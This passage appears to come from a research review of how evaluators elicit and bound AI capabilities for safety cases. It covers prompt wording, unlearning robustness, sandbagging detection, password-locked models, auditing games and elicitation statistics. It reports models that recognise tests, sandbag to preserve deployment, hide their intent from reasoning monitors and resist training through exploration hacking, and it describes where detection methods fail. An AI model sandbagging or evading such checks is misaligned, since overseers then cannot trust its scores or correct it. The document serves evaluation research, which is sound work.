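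In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions written in Roman letters reduced the probability of the right answer to such a question from 0.54 to below 0.001. When the same question was in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Differences within a single language and script were smaller. After unlearning, a model gave the name of an invented author a probability of 0.83 under one English phrasing and 0.62 under another. This is a single illustrative pair, and the unlearning had plainly not worked well under either phrasing.

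Averages across languages show the same problem. On a scale where 100% means that a model matches one that never learned the facts, the unlearning method RMU removed all of the measured knowledge in the language used for unlearning. It removed an average of 63.5% when both the question and the answer were in a different language. The gap isn't inevitable, because another method, GradDiff, scored 99.7% in the language used for unlearning and 110.5% in the others. But GradDiff still left some knowledge accessible in the language where it performed worst.

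The form of a conversation can also affect scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that unlearning cut Llama 3 8B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 67% to about 25% when each question stood alone. In one kind of longer conversation, which gave the model no information about the right answer, six of the seven unlearned versions scored between 41% and 53%. The seventh, which used RMU, stayed near chance. It also responded less to correction, so Pan and Wang suspect that it had become rigid rather than forgotten more thoroughly. Zephyr 7B, the other model tested, recovered much less in the same kind of conversation.

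Some methods still work when questions are reworded. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports identical results on original and paraphrased questions, though the model had only a billion parameters. In *ICCU* (2026), two methods performed well on paraphrases, but one of them did much worse when the questions were translated. Passing a paraphrase test is therefore not enough to show that a method will work when questions are changed in other ways.

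A better scoring rule is to count the most revealing answer that any version of a question produces, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does. This suits a safety case, where one revealing answer outweighs many unrevealing ones. For knowledge that the model is supposed to keep, the paper uses the average across versions instead. It keeps the judge model's instructions the same throughout.

### Wording that reveals a test

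Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model sandbags when it detects a test, its low score could stay the same across many paraphrases, because they may all still sound like exam questions.

Rewording can make a test harder to recognise. In the preliminary work *rephrasing reduces eval awareness*, Atharva rewrote mathematics questions to sound less like test items, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally could no longer identify them as part of an evaluation. Atharva asked the model directly whether a text came from an evaluation, but a model might not consider this unless asked, and the question itself might make it suspicious.

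The instructions surrounding a question also affect results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness disappeared, even in capable models, after researchers removed system prompt instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to resemble real requests and tested whether the less test-like wording changed what models did. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while the shares of honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. The smallest model showed no significant change.

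But the rewriting may have altered the task. In one example, the original prompt had the model play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the new version a user who wanted a promotion asked for advice on spreading them. Playing a dishonest character is different from helping a dishonest person, so part of the change may not be due to evaluation awareness. Most of the rewritten prompts still counted as test-like on the researchers' own measure. The experiment also concerned honesty, so it can't show whether exam-like wording lowers scores on tests of ability.

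Reports about frontier models in 2026 strengthen this concern. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and sandbagged to preserve its deployment. METR's main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was evaluation awareness.

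Anthropic checked for sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 by having a judge model review 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected that this check relies on a model revealing its intention in reasoning that people can read. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever saying so, but thezvi doubted that this would remain true of later models.

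Searching a model's transcripts for remarks about testing can miss differences in how it behaves when a task looks like a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain programming habit more often in test-like tasks. They then altered one model's written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points.

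Evaluators can also intervene inside the model. In biology knowledge tests described in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. If a score rises under this kind of intervention, the model may have been scoring lower because it recognized the test. If the score doesn't rise, that is some evidence against sandbagging, provided the intervention worked and did not damage the model's other abilities.

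### Detecting sandbagging from patterns of answers

Simple sandbagging can leave a statistical trace. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each item is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. In their version, the probability of a correct answer is:

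1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

If a model has ability 0 and *a* is 1, it should get an easy item (difficulty −3) right 95% of the time and a hard item (difficulty 3) right 5% of the time. It is about 400 times less likely to fail the easy item and solve the hard one than to do the reverse. A "person-fit" statistic combines such probabilities over the whole test to flag models with unlikely patterns of answers.

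Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on models whose prompts told them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 90% of runs in which models changed their behaviour only on one category of question, and 97% of runs in which they changed it only after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were more cautious throughout, because their answers resembled those of an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing the model's results with its past results caught most of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all runs.

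These figures come from tests of refusal, where "ability" means giving the answer the benchmark scores as safe. They don't show how well the method would detect hidden skill at hacking or biology. The models were also following simple instructions to change their behaviour, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to evade detection might succeed. A new model has no past results of its own, so the second check would be hardest to use before its first release.

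The method would similarly miss a badly phrased template that made every item equally harder, because the model would just look weaker. It could flag a template that made the model fail easy items but not hard ones.

### Comparisons with a released model

A developer may argue that a model is no more capable than one already in use, instead of showing that it is below a threshold. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's more capable models. Such a comparison helps when a template is equally bad for both models, because the template lowers both scores and leaves the difference about the same.

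The comparison fails when a template suits one model better than the other. When many models are ranked, paraphrasing the questions mostly preserves the order, but models with similar scores often swap ranks, and a new model may score close to the one it is compared with. In the invented example below, a developer tests a released model and a new one with three phrasings of the same cyber tasks.

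| Phrasing | Released model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A, tuned on the released model | 34% | 30% |
| B, tuned on neither | 29% | 33% |
| C, tuned on the new model | 27% | 45% |

If the developer reuses phrasing A, the new model seems less capable. The comparison is unfair because the evaluators had months to adapt that prompt to the released model and did nothing similar for the new one. This mistake is easy to make because using the same prompt for both models looks like the fairest test.

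Phrasing B reverses the order without refuting the safety claim. The new model's best score is then 33%, still just below the released model's best of 34%. Phrasing C does refute it, since a user who found that wording would get 45% from the new model and no known wording gets more than 34% from the old one. Using the notation from earlier, the claim requires that:

highest *s*(*p*) for the new model ≤ highest *s*(*p*) for the released model

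A fair comparison of two models puts the same effort into finding a good prompt for each, even if the prompts end up different. The final scores should come from questions held out of that search, or the model with the luckier search will look more capable.

In the biology tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the ranking of two models changed with the question format. On the multiple-choice questions that remained after they removed the guessable ones, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% and Tulu-3 8B scored 61.4%. In the cloze format, Tulu-3 led by 49.8% to 46.3%. The two sets of questions were not identical, and gaps of three or four points on about a thousand questions could partly be chance. Still, a developer releasing Tulu-3 could have cited the multiple-choice result to claim that the model knew no more than Llama, which the cloze result would have contradicted.

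### Several tests with the same weakness

A developer might reply that a safety case rarely depends on one test. It may include multiple-choice questions, agent tasks and expert red-teaming, which are unlikely to all miss the same capability. This is a good argument if the tests fail for separate reasons. Three independent tests that each have a 20% chance of missing a capability would all miss it only 0.8% of the time.

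A shared template can undo most of that benefit. Suppose the template has a 15% chance of preventing the model from showing what it can do, in which case all three tests fail. Other, independent problems bring each test's total chance of failure to the same 20%. All three then miss the capability together about 15% of the time, which is hardly better than the 20% for a single test.

The number of benchmarks is a poor guide to how much separate evidence they provide. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained 77% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight safety benchmarks. Overlap can also come from the testing software. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but the opening phrase that misled ECO's classifier appeared in all three parts, so good results on all three would not have been three separate confirmations.

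Batalis recommends using complementary evaluations to fill the gaps between what a test measured and what people want to conclude. To check whether tests are complementary in this sense, an evaluator can compare their full prompts, including the system prompt, answer format, agent software and judge's instructions. If the tests share an element, the evaluator can replace it and rerun a sample from each test. If the scores all rise, the original low scores had a common cause and should count as one piece of evidence.

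Some of the best evidence in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments passes this check. The cloze and multiple-choice questions used different formats, and the resistance to further training did not depend on finding a clever prompt. These results all indicated that filtering had reduced the models' knowledge, but they relied on the same bank of biology questions, so they could all miss dangerous knowledge the bank did not cover.

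Varying the prompt templates offers less protection against sandbagging. A model that recognises tests by their subject, or by how implausible the task is, may recognise every test in the safety case however it is worded. Evidence from further training or from the model's internal activity is more useful than another set of prompts, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

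## How evaluators search for a model's best performance

Elicitation requires both scientific method and practical skill. According to UK AISI, it can improve a model's performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computation. UK AISI wrote its elicitation protocol as a checklist for its own researchers because their methods were inconsistent and often didn't carry over from one model or task to another.

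*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice to outside evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The guide covers existing automated tests. It doesn't cover the extra problems of testing agents, though many of its practices apply to agent tests too.

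### From a baseline to further training

Suppose an evaluator has 80 hacking tasks and wants to know the best a new model can do on them. The first step is to measure a baseline score with a plain prompt and ordinary settings. Without one, the evaluator can't tell how much any later change has helped. UK AISI also tells its researchers to choose their type of analysis as part of the design.

Next, the evaluator runs a pilot on a handful of tasks, which should reveal bugs before paying for a full run. The Network suggests comparing early results with scores that the developer or others have published. A large difference may mean that the model isn't running properly. Companies that host the same model can compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can read, and either change can make it less capable.

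The evaluator then reads transcripts, especially of failed runs, and sorts the failures by cause, such as misread instructions, formatting errors or refusals. UK AISI's checklist covers finding and fixing "egregious failures". For example, if the model can't submit an answer in the required format, improving the rest of the prompt won't raise the score.

Refining the prompt is worthwhile only after that. The evaluator can do this by hand or have a language model suggest revisions. Some changes clarify the task, while others add instructions to plan ahead or divide the task into parts. A language model can easily write hundreds of prompts, but they may all resemble the one it started from, so it helps to have several people write prompts independently. The Network advises recording each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. UK AISI's researchers also report changes that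 didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

After that, the evaluator can add tools, such as a command line or internet access, and give the model more computation. The model might reason for longer, produce several answers and pick the best, or work with copies of itself that criticise each other's ideas. It is best to test these additions separately as well as together, which Project Naptime did not do.

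Further training on the task makes sense as the last step, because it requires examples of good solutions and deeper access to the model.

The Network recommends that evaluators comparing models grade them all the same way, but it allows the prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Taking the highest score from many prompts can overstate a model's performance, because scores vary by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, running each task once per prompt, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task regardless of the wording. The 20 scores will average about 30%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, but the highest will be about 44% on average.

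If the capability threshold is 40%, the evaluator will probably report that the model has reached it, although no prompt made the model any better. The evaluator can correct this by running the highest-scoring prompt on 40 new tasks. Its expected score on those tasks is 30%, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over.

The same noise can hide a prompt that works better. If one of the 20 prompts raises the model's chance on each task to 45% and the other 19 leave it at 30%, the better prompt will score highest only a little more than half the time. Otherwise, at least one of the others will match or beat it by luck, and the evaluator may discard the better prompt. Running the top few prompts again before choosing between them makes this less likely.

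To prevent inflated scores, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings.
- A held-out set with 20% to 30% of the tasks, for the final score only.

The evaluator must not look at the held-out tasks while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Near-duplicate tasks, such as two that involve the same flaw in slightly different programs, belong in the same set because a prompt tuned on one may contain a hint for the other.

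With 80 tasks, the evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 56 for tuning and 20 for the final score. A score of 30% on 20 tasks would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the model's true success rate could easily be 15% or 45%. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of tasks can tune on a small share of them. One with a few dozen could rotate the sets, choosing a prompt on some tasks and scoring it on the rest, until each task has been held out once.

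Choosing the luckiest prompt inflates a model's score, so it mainly causes false alarms. If the highest score on the tuning tasks is still well below the threshold, the inflation strengthens the evidence that none of those prompts would reach it. But inflation can also end a search too early. An evaluator who sees the score rise from 30% to 44% may believe the prompt has brought out the model's full ability, when the increase was due to chance.

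### When elicitation gives an upper limit

A held-out score estimates how well one prompt works on new tasks, but an inability argument needs an upper limit on the model's performance with any prompt a realistic user might try. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer examines when elicitation can provide such a limit. He distinguishes the risk that a person will get more out of the model than the evaluators did from the risk that the model will do more in real use than it did in the test.

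To assess the danger from people misusing a model, Clymer compares the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. Both groups can read about new techniques as researchers publish them. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as techniques improve and respond if the model becomes dangerous. This doesn't work for a model anyone can download, since no red team can stand in for the whole research community.

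The other danger is harder to rule out. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model. Clymer's argument for this approach has three parts:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model might underperform. It might sandbag, avoid harmful tasks, or imitate what a typical person would write when it could do better.
2. Helpful-only training removes any of these habits that also appear during that training. A general reluctance to cause harm should disappear if the training includes some dangerous tasks.
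3. The developer shows that the remaining kinds of underperformance are unlikely.

The argument can fail at the last part, because a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most, and ordinary training may never include those tasks. Developers could look for a sudden departure from the trend set by earlier models, or for a model that fails easy problems while solving hard ones. But Clymer points out that some abilities are difficult to predict, so a low score on them wouldn't look suspicious. He also thought that the models of the time couldn't sandbag this selectively, which is harder to assume now that Apollo Research has reported sandbagging by Muse Spark.

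Helpful-only training can miss a failure caused by wording in the same way. It will probably correct a model's tendency to answer every question too briefly, but it may not fix a failure that occurs only because one test has an unusual answer format, since the training may never have included anything similar.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. This supports an upper limit if the model would underperform on the training tasks too, if doing so counts against it in training, and if the training then removes the behaviour. Clymer describes problems with each condition:

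- There may be too few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is among the other five, the training never corrects it.
- Human examples may not suit the model, as Balesni and colleagues also warned. AI agents in one test of research skills checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.
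- The model may notice that it didn't write the text it is learning from. It could then imitate good examples during training and still sandbag when it writes its own answers.
- Good examples are expensive, and a few may not be enough to change the behaviour.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples, so it avoids some of these problems, but it can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. If the model deliberately avoids the strategies that work, there is nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

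Clymer considers the effectiveness of elicitation an empirical question and recommends testing it on models that developers have deliberately made to underperform.

### Tests on models with hidden abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure the model's performance with the password.

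Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject often recovered hidden ability in others.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When trained on examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models surpassed it but often stayed far below their performance with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may therefore be unreliable when a model is better than the people who write its examples. Reinforcement learning also recovered much of the hidden ability, but only if the locked model already succeeded some of the time. On mathematics, reinforcement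 learning did badly when the locked model imitated a model that could solve hardly any problems.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game*, which tested prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Steering, which adds to the numbers inside a model as it runs, failed. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

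Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that does work. They measured certain internal values while a model was answering honestly, then set them to the same levels while it was sandbagging. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. The method needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged responses. But an evaluator needs some honest behaviour to copy, and a real sandbagging model might not provide any. The method also failed on models protected by circuit breaking.

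### An auditing game

All of these researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise at UK AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of them.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. It had relied heavily on system prompts, expecting a good prompt to help a sandbagging model much more than an honest one. But honest models improved too, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, gained less from prompting than two of the honest models.

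In effect, ordinary prompt sensitivity hid the sandbagging. A large improvement after rewording the prompt shows that the first score was too low, but not whether the model was holding back, and a small improvement doesn't rule out hidden ability.

The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution for each test, and Cedar's performance rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time before trying this on the other sandbagging model, Oak, but Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on a hacking test by about 35 points.

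However, Oak's password raised its score on the same test by only 13 points, so the training seems to have done more than reveal what the model was hiding. An honest model also gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Some of these gains may come from selection, because the team kept the training stage with the largest improvement on the test. Training may also have taught the models something new. This matters little if attackers can fine-tune the model, but the scores after training could overstate the risk from attackers who can only send it prompts.

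The results also depended on what the training covered. Training on examples from other tests helped recover the hidden performance of Cedar, which sandbagged widely, but not of Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Training the models not to refuse didn't help with either.

### Resistance to training

Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly succeeded with reinforcement learning, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained reasoning models to resist it by following particular strategies for underperforming on biology or AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning on those tasks then failed to restore performance, even though the models still did well on related tasks. A developer who saw no improvement might conclude that the models lacked the ability.

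Fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly restored the ability. Monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could also detect the resistance. Jang and colleagues had trained their models to resist, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would resist by itself. But they also found that frontier models with enough information about their training sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back.

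Fine-tuning on correct examples has worked best in these experiments, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach. But most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to underperform, often with a simple switch. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to pursue its own goals. Greenblatt and colleagues found limited support for this in a small experiment, where models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned to hide it afterwards.

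### Whether fine-tuning removes dependence on wording

Fine-tuning probably reduces a model's dependence on wording, but the evidence is indirect. The most relevant result comes from a variation on the password experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with a difference in format, so that the model did well when questions and answers had one format and badly when they had another. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability about as easily as it had with the password. A model that fails because of an awkward format may therefore need only a few good examples in that format to do well.

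Clymer offers an explanation that he presents as plausible but unproven. If two prompts differ only slightly, a small change to the model may be enough to make it treat them alike, and training could find that change from a few examples.

But good performance in the format used for training doesn't guarantee good performance in other formats. Oak shows that a model can improve on the tests it is trained on and still underperform on another. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise had little success when they trained locked models only on a subject that the original locking hadn't included. Rewording a question is a smaller change than switching subjects, so it may cause less of a problem than these results suggest.

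An evaluator can measure how much scores still depend on wording after fine-tuning by training the model on examples in several phrasings and testing it on new ones. Suppose scores across the new phrasings ranged from 12% to 38% before training and from 41% to 46% afterwards. Training would have removed most of the dependence on wording and shown that the original prompts had all understated the model's ability. If the range stayed wide, the evaluator would have to keep searching for better prompts even after fine-tuning.

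### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can almost always try another prompt, so they need a reason to stop. The usual standard is to make at least as much effort as a likely attacker would. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defines elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's. It says the right amount of effort is still an open question, but that requiring more than an attacker would make, after allowing for the quality of the work, is probably too conservative.

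Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, argued that evaluators have to be better than attackers. The disagreement is partly about which attackers to count. An evaluator can easily match one amateur who spends a weekend on the problem, but matching a thousand is harder because only one of them has to find a prompt that works, and they can share it with the rest. Attackers may also have months, while a test before release may last days. But evaluators have advantages that most attackers lack, including models that don't refuse, correct solutions to train on and a clear score for every attempt.

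Hours alone are a poor measure of effort. In the auditing game, the blue team spent 160 hours investigating without training the models and got mostly wrong answers, while training on one worked example per test was enough to unlock Cedar's hidden capabilities. A developer who claims to have matched an attacker's effort should therefore compare methods, skills and computing budgets as well as time.

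Company policies rarely go into this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company gave reasons to believe its elicitation was thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, although neither gave specific quantities. Five companies scored zero.

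Most companies did no better at planning for later improvements. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on accounting for how fine-tuning, agent software and similar additions could make a model more capable. Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with 50%. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies didn't track changes outside the company, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Elicitation effort that matched an attacker's at release may be less than an attacker can manage a year later.

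These scores measure companies' written policies at the time of the review. A company may do more than its policy promises, or less, and some policies have since changed. Anthropic, for example, has published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could check whether a developer searched hard enough, but only with the methods that the access they are given allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information and the ability to fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them view and change the model's internal activity.

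The table shows what evaluators need for the methods in this section.

| Method | Access needed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Revising prompts | Sending prompts before release | Black-box |
| Separating refusals from inability | A helpful-only model, its full written reasoning, and control over safety filters | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning on correct examples | Training on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box |
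| Changing internal values, as Le and colleagues did | Full access to internal activity | White-box |

An evaluator with only black-box access would be in roughly the same position as the blue team before the team could train the models. If prompting failed to reveal a capability, the evaluator couldn't check that result by training the model, which was the method that worked best in the hidden-ability experiments.

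Evaluators also need information from the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing details such as the system prompt, the tools the model will have, the settings of the released version and the results of internal tests. These details help an evaluator recognise when a poor score comes from the test setup. They also let the evaluator repeat the developer's search and try prompts the developer didn't.

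Time limits also restrict the search. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own agent software or repeat runs that went wrong. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during those 20 days, so that the version people receive differs from the one the evaluators tested.

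Developers also have security reasons to limit access. Someone could use a helpful-only model to help with an attack, and detailed outputs can reveal how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and closing accounts after an agreed period. An evaluator could then fine-tune and test a model without holding a copy.

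## Estimating capability across many phrasings

An evaluator who searches for better prompts ends up with a different score for each phrasing. Suppose a model scores 31%, 38%, 40%, 44% and 52% on the same cyber test under five phrasings, and the capability threshold is 50%. The average, 41%, is below the threshold, but the highest score is above it. The right figure to report depends on what the developer claims in the safety case.

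### Four quantities and the claims they support

The table lists four quantities an evaluator might want to estimate. Each refers to the phrasings that a realistic user might try.

| Quantity | Meaning | Safety claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The expected score of a phrasing picked at random | Ordinary users get little help from the model |
| High quantile, such as the 95th percentile | The score that only 5% of phrasings exceed | A user who writes good prompts stays below the threshold |
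| Best phrasing | The highest score under any phrasing | The model can't do the task, whatever anyone asks |
| Success within *k* attempts | The chance that at least one of *k* attempts works | An attacker who keeps trying will probably never succeed |

The average score across phrasings is useful for comparing models and for estimating how much a model helps a large group of people. It is a poor estimate of how much the model helps an attacker who can discard bad prompts and keep good ones.

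A high quantile gives a closer estimate of what that attacker could achieve. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, interpret the median as typical performance and the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. They suggest the 5th percentile for consumer products, where many users know nothing about prompt design.

An inability argument needs the score from the best phrasing. This is the hardest of the four to estimate, because adding phrasings to the set can raise the highest score but never lower it. A developer therefore has to state how wide a search the claim covers, and should also state whether "best" means the best single template for the whole test or the best phrasing for each item. Cao and colleagues calculated the second kind of score, which is usually higher, though a single phrasing might not reach it across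 the whole test. However, an attacker who wants to break into one particular network can choose a prompt for that network alone.

The chance of success within *k* attempts measures how likely an attacker is to get a single harmful result, rather than how well the model scores on a test. It matters most when the attacker needs only one success and can recognise it, as with a working exploit.

Some summary scores suit none of these claims. *State of What Art?* (2024) proposes multiplying a model's highest score by 1 − (highest − average), which rewards models that do well under every phrasing. This is sensible for choosing a chatbot, but a model with a highest score of 55% and an average of 40% would get 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47%. A regulator with a 50% limit would then pass the model because its scores vary across phrasings, even though some users could push it to 55%.

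### Why more items don't reduce uncertainty about wording

Even the average is uncertain, because the evaluator has tried only some of the possible items and phrasings. Suppose the evaluator gives a model *N* items under each of *V* phrasings and runs every combination *R* times. The variance of the mean score is then:

item variance / *N* + between-phrasing variance / *V* + interaction variance / (*NV*) + run-to-run variance / (*NVR*)

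The interaction variance covers phrasings that help with some items and hurt with others. (Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, counts everything except item variance as the prompt's share.) Only the between-phrasing term is not divided by *N*. A template that lowers the model's score by six points on every item will do the same on the next thousand items, so adding items, like adding runs, leaves this term unchanged.

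Suppose a model scores 40% on 100 items, the threshold is 50%, and scores under different phrasings have a standard deviation of 6 points. For right-or-wrong answers, the part of the variance that shrinks with more items is about 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or 0.0024. The part due to phrasing is 0.06², or 0.0036, divided by the number of phrasings. The standard error is the square root of their sum. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above the score, and an evaluator who uses this method will set the bound too low about 5% of the time.

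| Test | Standard error | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, wording ignored | 4.9 points | 48.1% |
| 100 items, one phrasing | 7.7 points | 52.7% |
| 10,000 items, one phrasing | 6.0 points | 49.9% |
| 100 items, ten phrasings | 5.3 points | 48.6% |

When the effect of wording is included, the data don't support the conclusion that the model is below the threshold, though an evaluator who ignored wording would conclude that it is. Adding nine phrasings would lower the bound more than multiplying the number of items by a hundred.

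The evaluator could use ten phrasings without running more items by dividing the 100 items among them, ten each. The bound on the average would be about the same. But ten items per phrasing are far too few to show which phrasings work better, since chance alone would spread their scores by about 15 points.

These bounds all concern the average score, but a safety claim may concern the score on the best phrasing. If the invented model's scores across phrasings follow a bell curve, about one phrasing in twenty reaches 50%. The expected highest score is about 49% among ten phrasings, 55% among 100 and 59% among 1,000. An evaluator who tried ten phrasings might see no score above 50%, while an attacker who tried 100 would probably find one. So a developer could correctly claim that the model's average is below 50% even though the inability claim was false.

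This calculation makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the evaluator knows the standard deviation. If the 6-point estimate came from ten phrasings, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 11 points, and at 11 the expected best score across 100 phrasings would be 68%. With only three phrasings, the range would be about 3 to 38 points, which is almost uninformative.

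The other assumption is that scores across phrasings follow a bell curve. In Project Naptime, adding one sentence could almost triple Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, a jump nobody would have predicted from the small differences between ordinary paraphrases. If one phrasing in 50 contains an addition with that large an effect, a random sample of ten will miss it 82% of the time, and the spread among those ten scores won't reveal that it exists.

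### Messing's account of total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures the error due to wording alongside other sources of error, including the choice of judge model. It adapts generalizability theory, which education researchers developed to work out how much of a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners.

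An evaluator starts with a pilot that runs every combination of item, phrasing and judge several times. The evaluator then uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these sources and from their interactions. These estimates go into a longer version of the variance formula, with extra terms for judges and for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The formula predicts the standard error of any planned test, so the evaluator can compare designs before paying for one.

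In two of Messing's main applications, wording contributed little. The first used AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models give unsafe answers. Three judge models rated 141 answers from four chatbots, and Messing varied the instructions to the judges. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean, while the choice of judges accounted for 43.8%. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 20.8% from differences among answers within each hazard category.

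But a further 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same change of wording. A phrasing that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient, so these effects partly cancelled out across the panel. They can't cancel out with a single judge, which may be why Zhang, who used only one, saw such large swings after rewording the judge's instructions.

Messing's second application was the academic benchmark MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, and the wording that varies is that of the question prompt. Messing tested three models on 200 questions. Differences among questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean, while all the terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four phrasings.

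An appendix splits the variance of single answers rather than of their mean. Wording effects shared by all items accounted for 0.5% of this variance on MMLU. Wording effects that differed between items accounted for 7.6% on MMLU and 4.0% on the safety test. These item-specific effects matter for any one item but mostly average out over a whole test.

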